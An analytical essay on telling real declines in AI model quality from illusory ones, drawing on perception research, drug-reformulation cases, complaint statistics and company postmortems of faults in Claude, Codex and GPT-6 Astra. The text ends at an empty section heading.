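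Other experiments have found the effect to be less general than the first seven studies suggested. Reviewing this work in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (2026), Caruso, Fox and colleagues explain that people widen a category as it becomes rarer if they sort items without feedback, but narrow it if they are told whether they were right. The narrowing matters wherever people search for rare dangers, such as weapons in luggage. In some experiments, searchers went from missing about 10% of targets to missing 30–40% or more because targets had become rarer.

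The widening is less reliable in practical tasks. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (2025), novices and experts looked for cancerous blood cells. With feedback, both groups became more reluctant to identify a cell as cancerous when cancerous cells were rare. Without feedback, neither group's standard changed significantly. Caruso and colleagues describe a similar result for road hazards, and only a weak widening in a study of skin lesions.

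The evidence on social judgments is mixed too. *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* reports that people widened their idea of mental illness as clear symptoms became rarer, but the effects were small. In a study of 419 young women, participants called more bodies overweight as thin bodies became more common. Clearer Thinking, which replicates published psychology experiments, repeated this one with 201 women. The effect was in the same direction but about a seventh of the size and not statistically significant. The replicators attribute this to the design, in which participants saw very few bodies in the range where opinions differ, so the result is only weak evidence against the effect. Albrecht and Spektor note that other researchers found the shift for women's bodies but not for men's, which is hard to explain if the shift is an automatic response to rarity.

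Shifting standards are most plausible where people never learn whether their judgments were right. A programmer soon finds out whether code runs, but may never get feedback on whether an AI model's prose is dull. One sign of shifting standards is that complaints continue at the same rate while the faults they describe become milder.

Replacing the human judge with a machine might not solve the problem. Albrecht and Spektor trained a small neural network on a similar sorting task and found that it was biased towards the more common category, missing 39% of the rarer items. Such a network would miss too many rare failures.

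### When the judge has changed

In 2003 the psychologists Richard Eibach, Lisa Libby and Thomas Gilovich argued that people often mistake a change in themselves for a change in the world. For example, a new parent starts to notice fast cars and broken glass, and concludes that the neighbourhood has become more dangerous. In *Unrecognized Changes in the Self Contribute to Exaggerated Judgments of External Decline*, Eibach, Libby and Ehrlinger (2012) report that common personal changes such as becoming a parent contribute to the belief that society is declining.

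However, parenthood does not seem to matter much for the belief in moral decline. In most of Mastroianni and Gilbert's studies, exploratory analyses found no significant difference between parents and non-parents, and in one, the non-parents saw more decline. These comparisons are a rough test, because many participants may have become parents before the earlier date they were asked about. But they suggest that a personal change affects beliefs about some kinds of decline and not others.

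People's abilities and tastes also affect whether they see a decline. Protzko and Schooler (2019), in *Kids these days*, asked American adults how today's children compare with those of the past. Authoritarian people were especially likely to think that children respect their elders less, and well-read people that children enjoy reading less. In a smaller study of 134 people, the average participant saw no change in children's intelligence, but those with higher vocabulary scores tended to see a decline. Authoritarianism did not predict beliefs about intelligence, so these participants were not simply gloomy about the young in general.

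Part of the explanation may be that people who are good at something notice when others are not. This could explain why they think poorly of today's children, but not why they see a decline, since they should judge earlier children just as harshly. Protzko and Schooler suggest that people also fill gaps in their memory of the past with what they themselves are like now. In their data, the more people said they enjoyed reading now, the more they remembered their childhood friends enjoying it. But once the researchers controlled for current enjoyment, better-read people remembered their friends enjoying it less.

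To test for cause and effect, Protzko and Schooler gave 1,500 adults a reading test and told them, at random, that they had scored in the top or bottom 15% of the population. Those told they had done badly thought themselves less well-read and remembered enjoying reading less as children. Through these memories, the false score reduced their belief that children today enjoy reading less, but the effect was tiny (a standardized size of 0.009) and only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). The false score did not significantly change what people remembered about their friends. The experiment gives some support to the idea that people project their present selves onto the past, but the effect explains very little of the belief in decline.

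In a 2022 follow-up, *Who Denigrates Today's Youth?*, the same two psychologists examined ten traits, including self-sufficiency and the ability to save money. Older people saw more decline than younger people in all ten, and the difference was statistically significant for every trait except intelligence. As with moral decline, this may be because older people are looking back over a longer period.

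None of this shows that children have not declined. Protzko and Schooler say they cannot rule out real declines in some areas, and a well-read adult may be the first to notice that children have stopped reading. An overseer faces the same difficulty when complaints come from the most skilled users. They may be better at spotting a real decline, or they may have outgrown the system and forgotten how easily it once impressed them. The overseer cannot tell which is true from their skill alone, and so has to let them judge old and new outputs side by side.

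### Less evidence for a decline than for an improvement

Even someone who sees and remembers everything accurately must decide when a few bad days amount to a lasting change. The psychologists Ed O'Brien and Nadav Klein found in 2017 that people are quicker to conclude that a decline is lasting than that an improvement is. Pacific Standard's *Negativity Can Be Pretty Human, Turns Out* describes the first of their ten studies, in which 239 participants read eight scenarios of gradual change, including one about an athlete's performance. Participants said how many bad signs would convince them of a lasting decline, or how many good signs would convince them of a lasting improvement, and the number was lower for bad signs.

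This difference can produce an illusion of decline by chance alone. For example, a system might never change and be equally likely to have a good week or a bad one. Suppose a user decides that it has got worse after three bad weeks in a row, but better only after five good weeks in a row. On average, it takes 14 weeks for the first run of three bad weeks to occur, and 62 for the first run of five good ones. The user's first verdict has about an 82% chance of being "worse".

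The real thresholds are uncertain, since people may not act on the number of signs they name in answer to a hypothetical question. But O'Brien and Klein found the same asymmetry by several methods. A separate paper of theirs, described in Chicago Booth's *The moral tipping point*, found that people need less evidence to decide that someone's character has worsened than to decide that it has improved. This evidence comes from one team, so independent replications would make it more convincing.

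People may also give little credit for partial improvements. *Losing Sight of Piecemeal Progress* reports fourteen experiments with 10,556 adults, who tended to dismiss improvements as "all the same" if they fell short of complete reform. Users who treat an update this way may overlook several modest gains and judge it by the one thing that got worse.

It makes sense to accept weaker evidence of decline than of improvement if missing a decline would do more harm than missing an improvement. But it is a mistake to then treat the two conclusions as equally well supported. Someone may be making this mistake if they report a decline after a short run of failures but have never remarked on an equally long run of successes.

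### From a possible cause to a particular report

A mechanism that could produce an illusion of decline does not show that any given report is an illusion. The people who complained correctly about Claude Code in spring 2026 presumably had the same rosy memories and unequal thresholds as everyone else. These biases are present whether or not quality has fallen, so an overseer who dismisses one report because its author might be biased could dismiss every report for the same reason.

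Even the traces are only weak evidence that a report of decline is wrong, so they are more useful for choosing what to check than for judging the report. Suppose that 70% of people who wrongly report a decline mention only the best old results, and that 60% of those who are right do the same. Hearing such a report would raise the odds that it is wrong by a factor of only 0.7 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.2.

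| Mechanism | Trace in the report | Check that removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Biased exposure and memory | Things are worse "in general", but the person's own cases are fine | Count good and bad results in random samples from both periods |
| Rosy memory | A few superb old results and no ordinary ones | Look at old outputs that nobody selected for quality |
| Shifting standard | As many complaints as before, about milder faults | Have the same judges rate old and new outputs together, unlabelled |
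| Change in the judge | Complaints come mainly from people whose skills or circumstances have changed | Have those people compare old and new outputs without knowing which is which |
| Unequal thresholds | A verdict after a short run of failures | Decide beforehand how much evidence to require, and require the same for a rise as for a fall |

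## Reading a wave of complaints

The number of complaints about a system depends on how many people use it and how readily they complain, as well as on its quality. The first two can change while quality stays level, so an overseer may be able to conclude less from a thousand reports of decline than they hope. In 2024, for example, a Reddit user argued that Anthropic had to investigate a supposed decline in its Claude model because "too many people are agreeing with me in the comments", according to The Decoder's *Users claim Claude AI is getting dumber, Anthropic says it's not*.

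### How many complaints chance can produce

Suppose a tool succeeds at 90% of its tasks and a user gives it 20 tasks a week. The user will see an average of two failures a week. The chance of exactly *k* failures is the number of ways to choose *k* tasks from 20, multiplied by 0.1ᵏ × 0.9²⁰⁻ᵏ. For zero to four failures, these chances add up to 95.7%, so the user will see five or more failures in about 4.3% of weeks.

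If 100,000 people use the tool in this way, about 4,300 of them each week will see it fail more than twice as often as usual, even though the tool hasn't changed. A few thousand truthful complaints are therefore no evidence of decline unless the overseer knows how many to expect.

The total number of bad weeks is very stable, though, and chance would rarely shift it by more than about 130 in either direction. A fall in the success rate from 90% to 88% would raise it to about 8,300, so an overseer who could count every bad week would spot even this small decline at once. In practice, the overseer usually sees only the complaints. If one in a hundred users who have a bad week posts about it, there will normally be 43 posts, and the decline would raise that to 83. But if a widely shared post prompts one in ten to complain, there will be 430 posts with no decline.

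Repeated bad weeks are stronger evidence of a decline. If nothing has changed, only about 8 of the 100,000 users will have had a bad week in each of the last three. If the success rate has fallen to 80%, about 5,100 will. These figures assume that everyone's tasks are equally hard. Some people always have harder tasks and more failures, so a run of bad weeks is the strongest evidence when the user had no such runs before.

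Chance can also make a tool seem to get worse for almost everyone who adopts it. Suppose a tool succeeds on 90% of tasks, and people try it on five tasks and keep it only if all five succeed. About 59% of them will keep it. These users have seen no failures so far, but 88% of them will see at least one in their next 20 tasks. The people whose trial went badly might have noticed an improvement, but they have stopped using the tool. Many people try a new model in the same few days after its launch, so they become disappointed at about the same time, which looks like a reaction to some event.

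Another common explanation is habituation, a shift in people's standards as they get used to a tool. The Decoder offered it in 2024, when Anthropic said it had not changed the model. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* mentioned it in April 2026, during the complaints about Claude Code that turned out to be correct. Habituation probably occurred both times, so it doesn't help tell the two waves apart.

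### GPT-6 Astra's first two weeks

OpenAI released its flagship model GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026. The company's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, described a staged release, beginning with a limited set of organizations. Business and Pro subscribers began to receive the model a day later, according to *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* (Hall, 2026). About a week after the launch, many users were complaining that the model had got worse.

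Selection and habituation would produce that timing. Some of the dissatisfaction also had nothing to do with a decline after launch. In *Astra for Coding*, the programmer Ronacher (2026) described letting the model work freely on a software project over a weekend. After 35 hours and about 4 billion tokens, the small units of text that a model processes, it had delivered nothing of value. Ronacher published this on September 7 and still called Astra impressive. Ronacher was criticizing how well the model did one kind of work, and did not claim that it had once been better.

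Other users may have been comparing Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In test results collected by the newsletter Latent Space at launch, Astra gave false answers less often than Sol, but scored two or three points lower on three tests and about 80 rating points lower on a test of professional tasks. Someone who switched models could correctly find Astra worse at a particular job from the first day. An overseer who looked only for changes made after launch would miss this.

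On September 12 the head of OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, confirmed that the team had found and fixed several faults with the help of users. The Chinese portal 新浪网's *OpenAI Codex产品负责人：已修复Astra多项质量问题，今日午夜前将重置* (2026) gives the details:

- Some "skills", which are reusable instructions that users had written for earlier models, took effect too often or kept Astra from checking its own work.
- An optional experiment in managing context, the earlier material a model keeps in view, could make it stop too soon or answer an old message. It affected roughly 4,000 to 5,000 users.
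- Some wrongly configured engines, the systems that run the model, measurably reduced quality for the small share of traffic that passed through them.

So an overseer who attributed the whole wave to habituation would have been wrong. But the number of complaints would not have revealed the second fault. If a million people used Codex in the way described above, 43,000 of them would have a bad week by chance, roughly ten times as many as the experiment affected. The content of the complaints could reveal the fault, because replying to an old message is an unusual failure that suggests a problem with context. OpenAI had also announced that Codex would handle context in a new way with Astra, so investigators had an obvious place to look.

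These findings do not fully establish that Astra declined after its launch. The trouble with old skills probably affected people as soon as they switched, and the published details do not include start dates for the other two faults. Users were right that something was wrong, but some may have wrongly believed that the model had worked better a few days earlier.

The complaints continued after the repairs. 凤凰网's *OpenAI着手修复GPT-6 Astra降智问题* (2026), posted on another Chinese portal on September 15, relays claims that Chinese-language users were the worst affected and that OpenAI was sending many of them to weaker models. Users said that an update released that day helped but did not end the problem. The article also notes that similar complaints appear a few days after every new release and suggests a shortage of computing power as one cause, but none of this establishes that OpenAI substituted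 a weaker model.

The article recommends a web page for testing that claim. Users give the model three random challenges and paste in the answers, and the page tries to identify the model from patterns in the "random" numbers it picks. This is better than asking people for their impressions, but the result means little without an error rate. If the page misidentified the model in only 2% of cases and 100,000 people tried it, about 2,000 of them would have false evidence to share.

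### Eltroxin and the effect of publicity

Medicines are a close parallel, because a manufacturer can reformulate a tablet without changing its name or active ingredient. Eltroxin is a brand of thyroxine (levothyroxine), a hormone for people with an underactive thyroid. Its formulation changed in New Zealand in 2007. Kate Faasse, Tim Cundy and Keith Petrie wrote in the *BMJ* in 2009 that the national monitoring centre had received 14 reports of adverse reactions to the drug in the previous 30 years and more than 1,400 in the 18 months after the change. That is about a 2,000-fold increase in the yearly rate.

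Tests found that the new tablets contained the right amount of the hormone, and complaints were most common where local media coverage was most intense. In a later study, the same research group found that reports of symptoms named in television news items rose after the broadcasts. News coverage can prompt people to report symptoms they already had, or to blame the tablets for them. It can also cause a nocebo effect, in which people have real symptoms because they expect a treatment to harm them, even when nothing is wrong with it.

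In a later New Zealand case, the effect of publicity is easier to separate from the effect of the change itself. In 2017 the government's drug-buying agency switched 45,000 patients to a new generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding* examines the news coverage that followed in 2018, including articles in February and April about patients who found the new tablets less effective or suffered nausea, headaches and suicidal thoughts. These articles appeared months after the switch. A fault in the tablets should have led to reports of problems soon after patients switched, so a sudden rise in reports just after the articles would point to the coverage.

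When the first complaints about Eltroxin came in, an overseer had good reason to take them seriously. Small differences in the dose of thyroxine matter, and switching between formulations can cause problems, as *Advancing drug safety and mitigating health concerns* explains. Faulty tablets are not rare. *Potency and Powder X-ray Diffraction (PXRD) Evaluation of Levothyroxine Sodium Tablets* counts 107 recalled levothyroxine formulations in the United States from 2012 to 2022. About 71% of the recalls were for manufacturing failures, and about a third of those were for tablets that were too weak. Blood tests of thyroid function also gave the overseer a way to check the complainants without relying on how they felt. Once the story was in the news, the number of further reports was weak evidence about the tablets.

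But the New Zealand surge does not show that the change was harmless to everyone. According to *Pharmacovigilance in Israel*, Eltroxin's formulation changed there in February 2011, and health professionals soon began receiving reports, mostly of underactive or overactive thyroids. They did not connect the problems with the new formulation because they did not know about it, so publicity cannot easily explain these early reports. The manufacturer had not passed on what it knew from similar changes in Denmark in 2006 and New Zealand in 2007, which kept the Israeli health ministry from acting in advance. Most of New Zealand's reports may well have come from publicity, and a smaller number from patients whose hormone levels had changed.

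### Budeprion and an explanation accepted too soon

In the American case, the regulator made the opposite mistake. In December 2006 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Budeprion XL 300 mg, a generic version of the antidepressant Wellbutrin XL. Both contain bupropion and release it slowly. In the first half of 2007 the FDA received 85 reports from people who had problems after switching to the generic, mainly a return of their depression. Some said they recovered after going back to the brand.

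In a 2008 review, the FDA concluded that the two products were equivalent. Depression often returns on its own, which the FDA considered a reasonable explanation for the reports. If 100,000 patients switch and 2% of them would relapse in any given month, 2,000 will relapse in the month after switching, whichever tablet they take. Chance could therefore have produced the 85 reports, but this calculation doesn't prove that it did.

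The FDA also had no direct measurement to check the complaints against. It had approved the 300 mg tablet based on tests of the 150 mg version, because high doses of bupropion can cause seizures in volunteers. As early as 2007, the testing company ConsumerLab found that the generic released 34% of its drug within two hours, compared with 8% for the brand. This laboratory test could not show what happened in patients' blood, but it gave a physical reason why the two products might differ.

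The FDA eventually sponsored its own study of the 300 mg tablets in 24 volunteers. In 2012 it announced that Budeprion XL 300 mg was not equivalent, because it did not release bupropion into the blood at the same rate and to the same extent, and the product left the market. The result does not prove that the tablets caused every relapse, but an overseer in 2007 could have known that nobody had tested the dose people were complaining about. That fact was a better guide than the small number of reports or the tendency of depression to recur.

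### Why France's Levothyrox remains disputed

In 2017 the manufacturer of Levothyrox, the leading thyroxine brand in France, replaced the lactose in its tablets with mannitol and citric acid. Patients in France reported about 32,000 adverse effects that year, 42% of all those collected in the country, according to *Monitoring Adverse Drug Events in Web Forums*. Most of the reports about Levothyrox concerned the new formula. Viard and colleagues reviewed 1,544 of the reports that patients sent to the monitoring centre in Nice and found no pharmacological explanation for the 1,372 that were about Levothyrox.

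*Patient involvement in pharmacovigilance*, which covers French reports from 2011 to 2020, found that patients' reports peaked in 2017 due to Levothyrox and the Mirena contraceptive device, but reports from health professionals did not. Publicity might have affected patients more than professionals. Doctors might also have discounted what patients told them, or left the reporting to patients who were already doing it. The difference between the two groups doesn't show which explanation is right.

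Unlike the FDA in 2007, the French authorities had a direct comparison. In a trial with 204 healthy volunteers, the old and new formulas delivered the same amount of hormone on average. But an average can hide differences between people. If half the volunteers absorbed 20% more from the new tablets and half absorbed 20% less, the average would not change.

Didier Concordet and colleagues reanalysed the trial in 2019 and found that more than half of the volunteers fell outside the range the trial used for the average. Critics replied that the same person absorbs different amounts of a drug on different days. Each volunteer had taken each formula only once, so nobody could tell how much of a person's difference came from the formula and how much from this ordinary variation. A trial that gave everyone each formula at least twice could have separated the two effects.

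A large French study of health insurance records, also published in 2019, found no increase in serious illness after the change, though patients visited doctors more often. This is good evidence against widespread serious harm, but weaker evidence about tiredness or dizziness, which seldom put anyone in hospital. In the summer of 2017, an overseer could have known that the formulas were equivalent on average and that the count of reports had become unreliable. Whether a minority of patients tolerated the new formula less well was unknown then and is still disputed.

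### Screening by the share of each complaint

Drug-safety monitors rely on reports that people choose to send, and they seldom know how many others had the same problem and didn't report it. Report totals are hard to compare even between two drugs. Schifano and Chiappini (2018), in *Is There a Potential of Misuse for Venlafaxine and Bupropion?*, start from European totals of 20,720 reports for bupropion and 47,516 for venlafaxine. The venlafaxine total might be larger only because more people take that drug.

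Monitors therefore often compare proportions of reports, a method called disproportionality analysis. They divide the proportion of a drug's reports that concern a particular reaction by the same proportion for other drugs, which gives the proportional reporting ratio. In 2001, Stephen Evans and colleagues proposed that a reaction deserves a closer look if the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three reports, and a chi-squared test gives a value of at least 4, which suggests more than chance.

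British reports about two thyroid hormones show why shares are useful. *Risk of Death and Adverse Effects in Patients on Liothyronine* counts 3,226 reports for levothyroxine between 1967 and 2024 and 292 for liothyronine, a less common treatment. Although levothyroxine had eleven times as many reports, the two had similar profiles. General complaints made up 17% of reactions for levothyroxine and 22% for liothyronine, a ratio of about 1.3.

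Someone overseeing an AI model can likewise compare the present with an ordinary month. In the invented figures below, a real fault has begun to make the model answer old messages, and at the same time a popular post has accused it of giving lazy answers.

| Kind of complaint | Ordinary month | This month |
|---|---|---|
| Answers an old message | 20 (2%) | 80 (2%) |
| Gives lazy answers | 100 (10%) | 2,400 (60%) |
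| Anything else | 880 (88%) | 1,520 (38%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 4,000 |

The share of complaints about laziness has risen sixfold, so a simple screen would flag it. The screen would miss the real fault, because the share of complaints about old messages has not changed. The flood of publicized complaints has enlarged the total, making every other share smaller than it would otherwise be.

To allow for that, the overseer can remove the complaints about laziness from both months. Old messages then account for 20 of 900 complaints (2.2%) in the ordinary month and 80 of 1,600 (5%) this month, a ratio of 2.25. If the share had stayed the same, about 36 complaints this month would have been about old messages, and a count as high as 80 would very rarely occur by chance.

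This masking can be severe. In the Nice data, a medicine with 17 of the 172 reports about other drugs would have had 10% of those reports, but only about 1% of all the reports reviewed. *Patient involvement in pharmacovigilance* made a similar correction for the whole country by removing reports about Levothyrox and the hormonal contraceptive device from every year. Patients' reports still rose between 2011 and 2020, so the publicized cases did not account for the whole increase.

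Removing the publicized complaints does not show whether they are true. To check, the overseer can look at reports sent before the post appeared. If the share that mentioned laziness had already doubled, the post may have spread news of a real problem. The method can also miss a model that gets worse at everything, because all kinds of complaint may rise together, which would keep every ratio close to 1.

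*Physicians' Trust in the FDA's Use of Product-Specific Pathways*, a survey of American doctors, gives a real example of an unusually high share. Of the 36 doctors who had heard concerns about generic bupropion, 27 (75%) said the concern was that it did not work as well as the brand, compared with 43% for the other eleven drugs taken together. The doctors may have heard this after the FDA's announcement, so the survey is not evidence that a screen would have caught the problem in 2007.

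### Which reports deserve more weight

A specific symptom helps an overseer find a fault, as the stale replies from Astra show. *Codex is rapidly degrading*, a post on OpenAI's forum, also describes specific symptoms. The user had worked with the web version of Codex since its first day and called it outstanding until an update in mid-September. Since then, the user reported, about two-thirds of tasks had hung or ended with Codex giving up. If a tool normally fails at 10% of tasks, someone who runs 20 tasks a week would see 13 or more failures by chance about once in 250 million weeks. Bad luck therefore cannot explain the reported failure rate, but harder tasks or a fault in the user's own project could. In October, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reported that OpenAI had found several smaller problems and changes in behaviour behind such complaints, but no single large cause.

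A specific complaint is weaker evidence once the symptom has been in the news, because people then know what to look for. A vague complaint can also be right, as "It doesn't work as well" was about Budeprion.

A report is stronger evidence if the problem began before the person had heard of any decline. Of the medicine cases, Israel's supports this most clearly, because even the health professionals were unaware of the change. People may misremember when a problem started, so the overseer should rely on dated records, such as blood tests or saved conversations, where they exist. For Astra, the public accounts do not include enough dates to separate the earliest complaints from those that followed the publicity.

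Complaints that cluster in one version or setting are also informative, but what they show depends largely on whether people know which version they have. Complaints about Levothyrox clustered heavily in the new formula, which fits both a fault in the tablets and a nocebo effect. Astra's users could not see which engine handled their requests, so if complaints came mainly from requests that passed through the wrongly configured engines, expectation could not explain the pattern. The claim that Chinese-language users suffered most is harder to interpret, because it might reflect worse service or more discussion on Chinese forums. The overseer could check by comparing failure rates in random samples of requests in Chinese and in other languages.

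The last useful feature is an example that others can reproduce. A single medical case can be informative if the patient tries more than one version of a drug. Elali and Grant (2024), in *Tolerance of Bupropion SR After Delayed-Onset Urticaria and Angioedema*, describe a 23-year-old man who developed severe hives and swelling four weeks after he started a slow-release form of bupropion. The reaction cleared within two weeks once he stopped the drug and took medicines for the symptoms, and he later tolerated a different release form. This suggests that something about the first product caused the reaction, though he did not take the two forms under the same conditions.

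Hana and Saharuddin (2025), in *A rare case report of delayed thyroxine hypersensitivity*, report the opposite pattern. A 45-year-old woman developed rashes and swelling on thyroxine, and the reaction persisted when she tried another preparation with antihistamines. A fault in one brand's formula would not easily explain this. Her doctors also used the Naranjo scale, a standard questionnaire that covers several points, including whether a reaction started after the drug and stopped without it.

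During the 2024 complaints, Anthropic asked users to send anything "specific or replicable". One bad answer from an AI model does not meet that standard. The Decoder's staff found that even reliable prompts sometimes gave poor results and that asking again usually helped. A user who suspects a fault should run the same prompt many times and report every result, including the good ones. If the prompt fails ten times out of ten, something is probably wrong, but the failures are evidence of a decline only if someone has a record of the same prompt working before.

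## Finding out what changed

If a prompt used to work and now fails, something has changed, but the failure alone does not show what. The cause is hard to find because an AI service has many separate parts under one name, and the company can change most of them without telling anyone.

### The layers behind one name

A company that runs an AI service can change any of these layers and keep the name:

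- the model's weights, the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds
- the chips and software that do the calculations, which can spoil the output of perfectly good weights
- the routing, which determines which server, and sometimes which model, handles a request
- the default effort, meaning how long the model reasons before answering if the user has not chosen a setting
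- the standing instructions that the company adds to every conversation
- the handling of memory, which determines how much of the earlier conversation the model still has in view

Effort, instructions and memory are part of the harness, the software around the model. Users' own tasks and computer setups are one more layer, which the company doesn't control.

"The model has not changed" usually refers only to the weights, so it can be true while the product gets worse. This happened with Claude Code in spring 2026. The programmer Willison (2026) concluded from Anthropic's explanation that three faults in the harness, not the models, had caused real problems for users.

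Other assurances are just as narrow. In September 2025 Anthropic told users that it never intentionally degrades its models because of demand. That statement was consistent with the faults it was then repairing, because they were unintentional. Users who say a company has secretly made its model worse can be right that quality fell but wrong about the cause.

### Claude in August and September 2025

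Three faults in Anthropic's servers overlapped that summer. The company's account, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025), gives their dates and effects.

| Fault | Dates | Models | Typical symptom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | From August 5; main fix September 4, last repairs by September 18 | Sonnet 4 | Worse answers, often throughout a conversation |
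| Wrongly configured servers | August 25 to September 2 | Sonnet 4, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 | Thai or Chinese characters in English text, errors in code |
| Error in choosing the next word | August 25–26 to September 12 | Haiku 3.5, probably some of Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | The same prompt works once and fails the next time |

The routing fault at first sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for a forthcoming version that could read much longer texts. On August 29 a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests sent many more to those servers, and the share peaked at 16% in one hour on August 31. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. The share was much lower for people who used Sonnet 4 through other companies, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon's service and staying below 0.0004% on Google's.

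The share of requests affected is a poor measure of how bad things were for any one user. Suppose 1,000 people send 50 messages each and 0.8% of the messages, or 400, go to the wrong server. If each message is routed independently, about 330 people will have at least one message misrouted, and most of them will have only one. If the router instead keeps each conversation on the server where it started, and each person's messages form a single conversation, all 400 misrouted messages will come from just eight people. Anthropic's routing was "sticky" in this way, though less strictly. Some users could therefore have a terrible week while their colleagues accurately reported no problems.

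The error in choosing words was the hardest to pin down. A model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next token and then picking among the likelier ones. Parts of this calculation ran at different levels of numerical precision, so they could give different results for which token was likeliest, and sometimes that token was dropped. In December 2024 engineers had added a workaround for a related problem. They removed it in August because they believed they had fixed the cause. This exposed a deeper fault in a shortcut for finding the likeliest tokens. Whether the fault appeared depended on unrelated factors, such as which operations ran just before and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic eventually replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation.

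Anthropic said its own tests "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting" (quoted in Willison, 2025). One reason it gave was that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Another may have been that the fault changed the overall failure rate too little to stand out. If going to the wrong server doubled a request's chance of failure from 10% to 20%, the early fault would have raised the overall rate to only 10.08%, and to 11.6% in the worst hour.

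The tests also did not run continuously on the systems that served the public, and a test that bypasses the router cannot reveal a fault in it. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most conversations that users had not sent in as feedback, which protected the users but made the faults harder to reproduce. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load change, because Anthropic had no clear way to compare reports with recent changes.

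Anthropic promised to run more sensitive tests in more places. In InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the software engineer Mike Hearn objects that the company should also have had narrow automatic tests of the code itself. A test checking that the most likely token is never dropped would have caught the third fault more directly than any measure of answer quality, if it ran under the conditions that triggered the fault.

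### Codex in autumn 2025

OpenAI's review of Codex, published on October 31, 2025, found no single large cause for the complaints. They had increased around September 15, when the company launched a new model for the tool, but neither its staff's use nor its main product figures showed anything wrong.

Tibo describes a new feedback system that let engineers trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that had handled it. The team sorted through more than 100 reports a day, removed over 60 feature flags (switches that turn parts of the software on or off), and moved all OpenAI employees to the setup that customers used. A group of engineers spent a week only proposing and testing possible causes.

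The team found causes in several layers of the system. To look for hardware problems, they modeled statistically whether users kept coming back from hour to hour, using details such as software version, time of day and machine type. Some older machines looked slightly worse, and direct tests showed the same thing, so the team withdrew them. Retention is a crude measure of quality because people stop working for many reasons, but it can point to a group of machines that nobody has specifically complained about.

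A fault in the part of the serving software that keeps the model's output in a required format could make the model switch languages mid-sentence. One English answer ended in Korean. The fault affected less than 0.25% of sessions, which could still mean nearly 2,500 in every million.

Memory handling had a wider effect. When a conversation nearly fills the space available, Codex has the model summarize it and continue from the summary, which is called compaction. Tests confirmed that performance fell as the number of compactions in a session rose, and a growing share of sessions used compaction. Users were also connecting Codex to more outside tools, which made their setups more complicated. Someone whose project was growing could therefore get steadily worse results without installing anything new. That person would be right that the results had got worse, but going back to last month's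 software would not help.

Some complaints were about speed. OpenAI found that response times had improved, but it also found sessions in which the model kept retrying a task with longer and longer time limits, so a user could wait longer for a finished task even though each response arrived sooner.

The team also ruled out several possible causes, including web search and two months of changes to the standing instructions. It found two extra line breaks in the text sent to the model, but concluded that they did not affect performance.

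In January 2026 an outside user found another cause. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, Fitch traced the slowdown to a security measure that OpenAI had merged on September 30 and shipped on October 1. The measure deleted certain settings that tell a computer where to find shared code libraries. On some users' machines, programs that Codex started could no longer find the fast libraries and silently fell back on slow ones. In Fitch's test, a calculation that should have taken 0.24 seconds took 2.7, about eleven times as long. According to Fitch, some work on graphics chips slowed by a factor of 100 to 300.

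The fault affected only people with particular setups, such as scientific computing environments, and nobody has published how many there were. It was hard to notice because the program deleted the settings before most of its logging had started, and it gave no warning. A user who checked the settings in an ordinary terminal would find them intact. Fitch reported the cause on January 8 with a way to reproduce it, and OpenAI merged a fix the next day, 100 days after the fault had shipped. The release notes thanked Fitch by username.

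This fault cannot explain all the complaints. Some began in mid-September, before the fault appeared. The fault was also in the version of Codex that people install on their own computers, so it does not explain why the forum user's web version deteriorated after an update that month. It may explain some of the later reports of slowness and timeouts.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

Anthropic made each of the three changes behind the Claude Code complaints to improve something else.

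On March 4 Anthropic lowered the default effort from high to medium, because at high effort the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the screen appeared frozen. Tests had shown slightly lower quality and much shorter waits for most tasks, so Anthropic knew about this decline but misjudged how much users would mind. It announced the change in a message in the product and later made the setting easier to see, but most users stayed on medium. It restored the higher default on April 7.

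The second change, on March 26, affected the model's reasoning, which Claude Code keeps in the conversation as a record of why the model made its edits. To save time and money, Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software cleared it again at every later turn. The model had less and less record of its reasons, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

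That fault got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and the staff's own use. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One of them, a change in how the software displayed reasoning, suppressed the fault in most sessions even when staff tested the public version. Confirming the cause took more than a week.

On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction limiting text between actions to 25 words, and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss in quality. During the investigation, engineers used a broader set of tests and removed lines from the instructions to see what each did. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

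A drop on one test out of many could be chance. If Anthropic ran 20 tests, each with a 5% chance of a spurious drop, there would be a 64% chance of at least one. But two models dropped on the same test, which is less likely to be chance. If their errors were independent, both would show a spurious drop on the same test only about 5% of the time across the 20 tests. Anthropic did not publish the number of tests or their margins of error, so the evidence against the instruction is reasonable but not conclusive, though withdrawing it had little downside.

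Anthropic also did not publish how many users each change affected, but the dates show which of the three changes could have affected someone with up-to-date software on a given day.

| Dates in 2026 | Lower default effort | Lost reasoning | Brevity instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 4–25 | Yes | No | No |
| March 26–April 6 | Yes | Yes | No |
| April 7–9 | No | Yes | No |
| April 10–15 | No | No | No |
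| April 16–19 | No | No | Yes |

A fault that first appeared between April 10 and 15 needs another explanation. The widely shared test result for Opus 4.6 came out in that period, on April 12. The brevity instruction was introduced on the same day as a new model, Opus 4.7, so a user who saw worse code that day could reasonably blame the model.

### Laurenzo's logs

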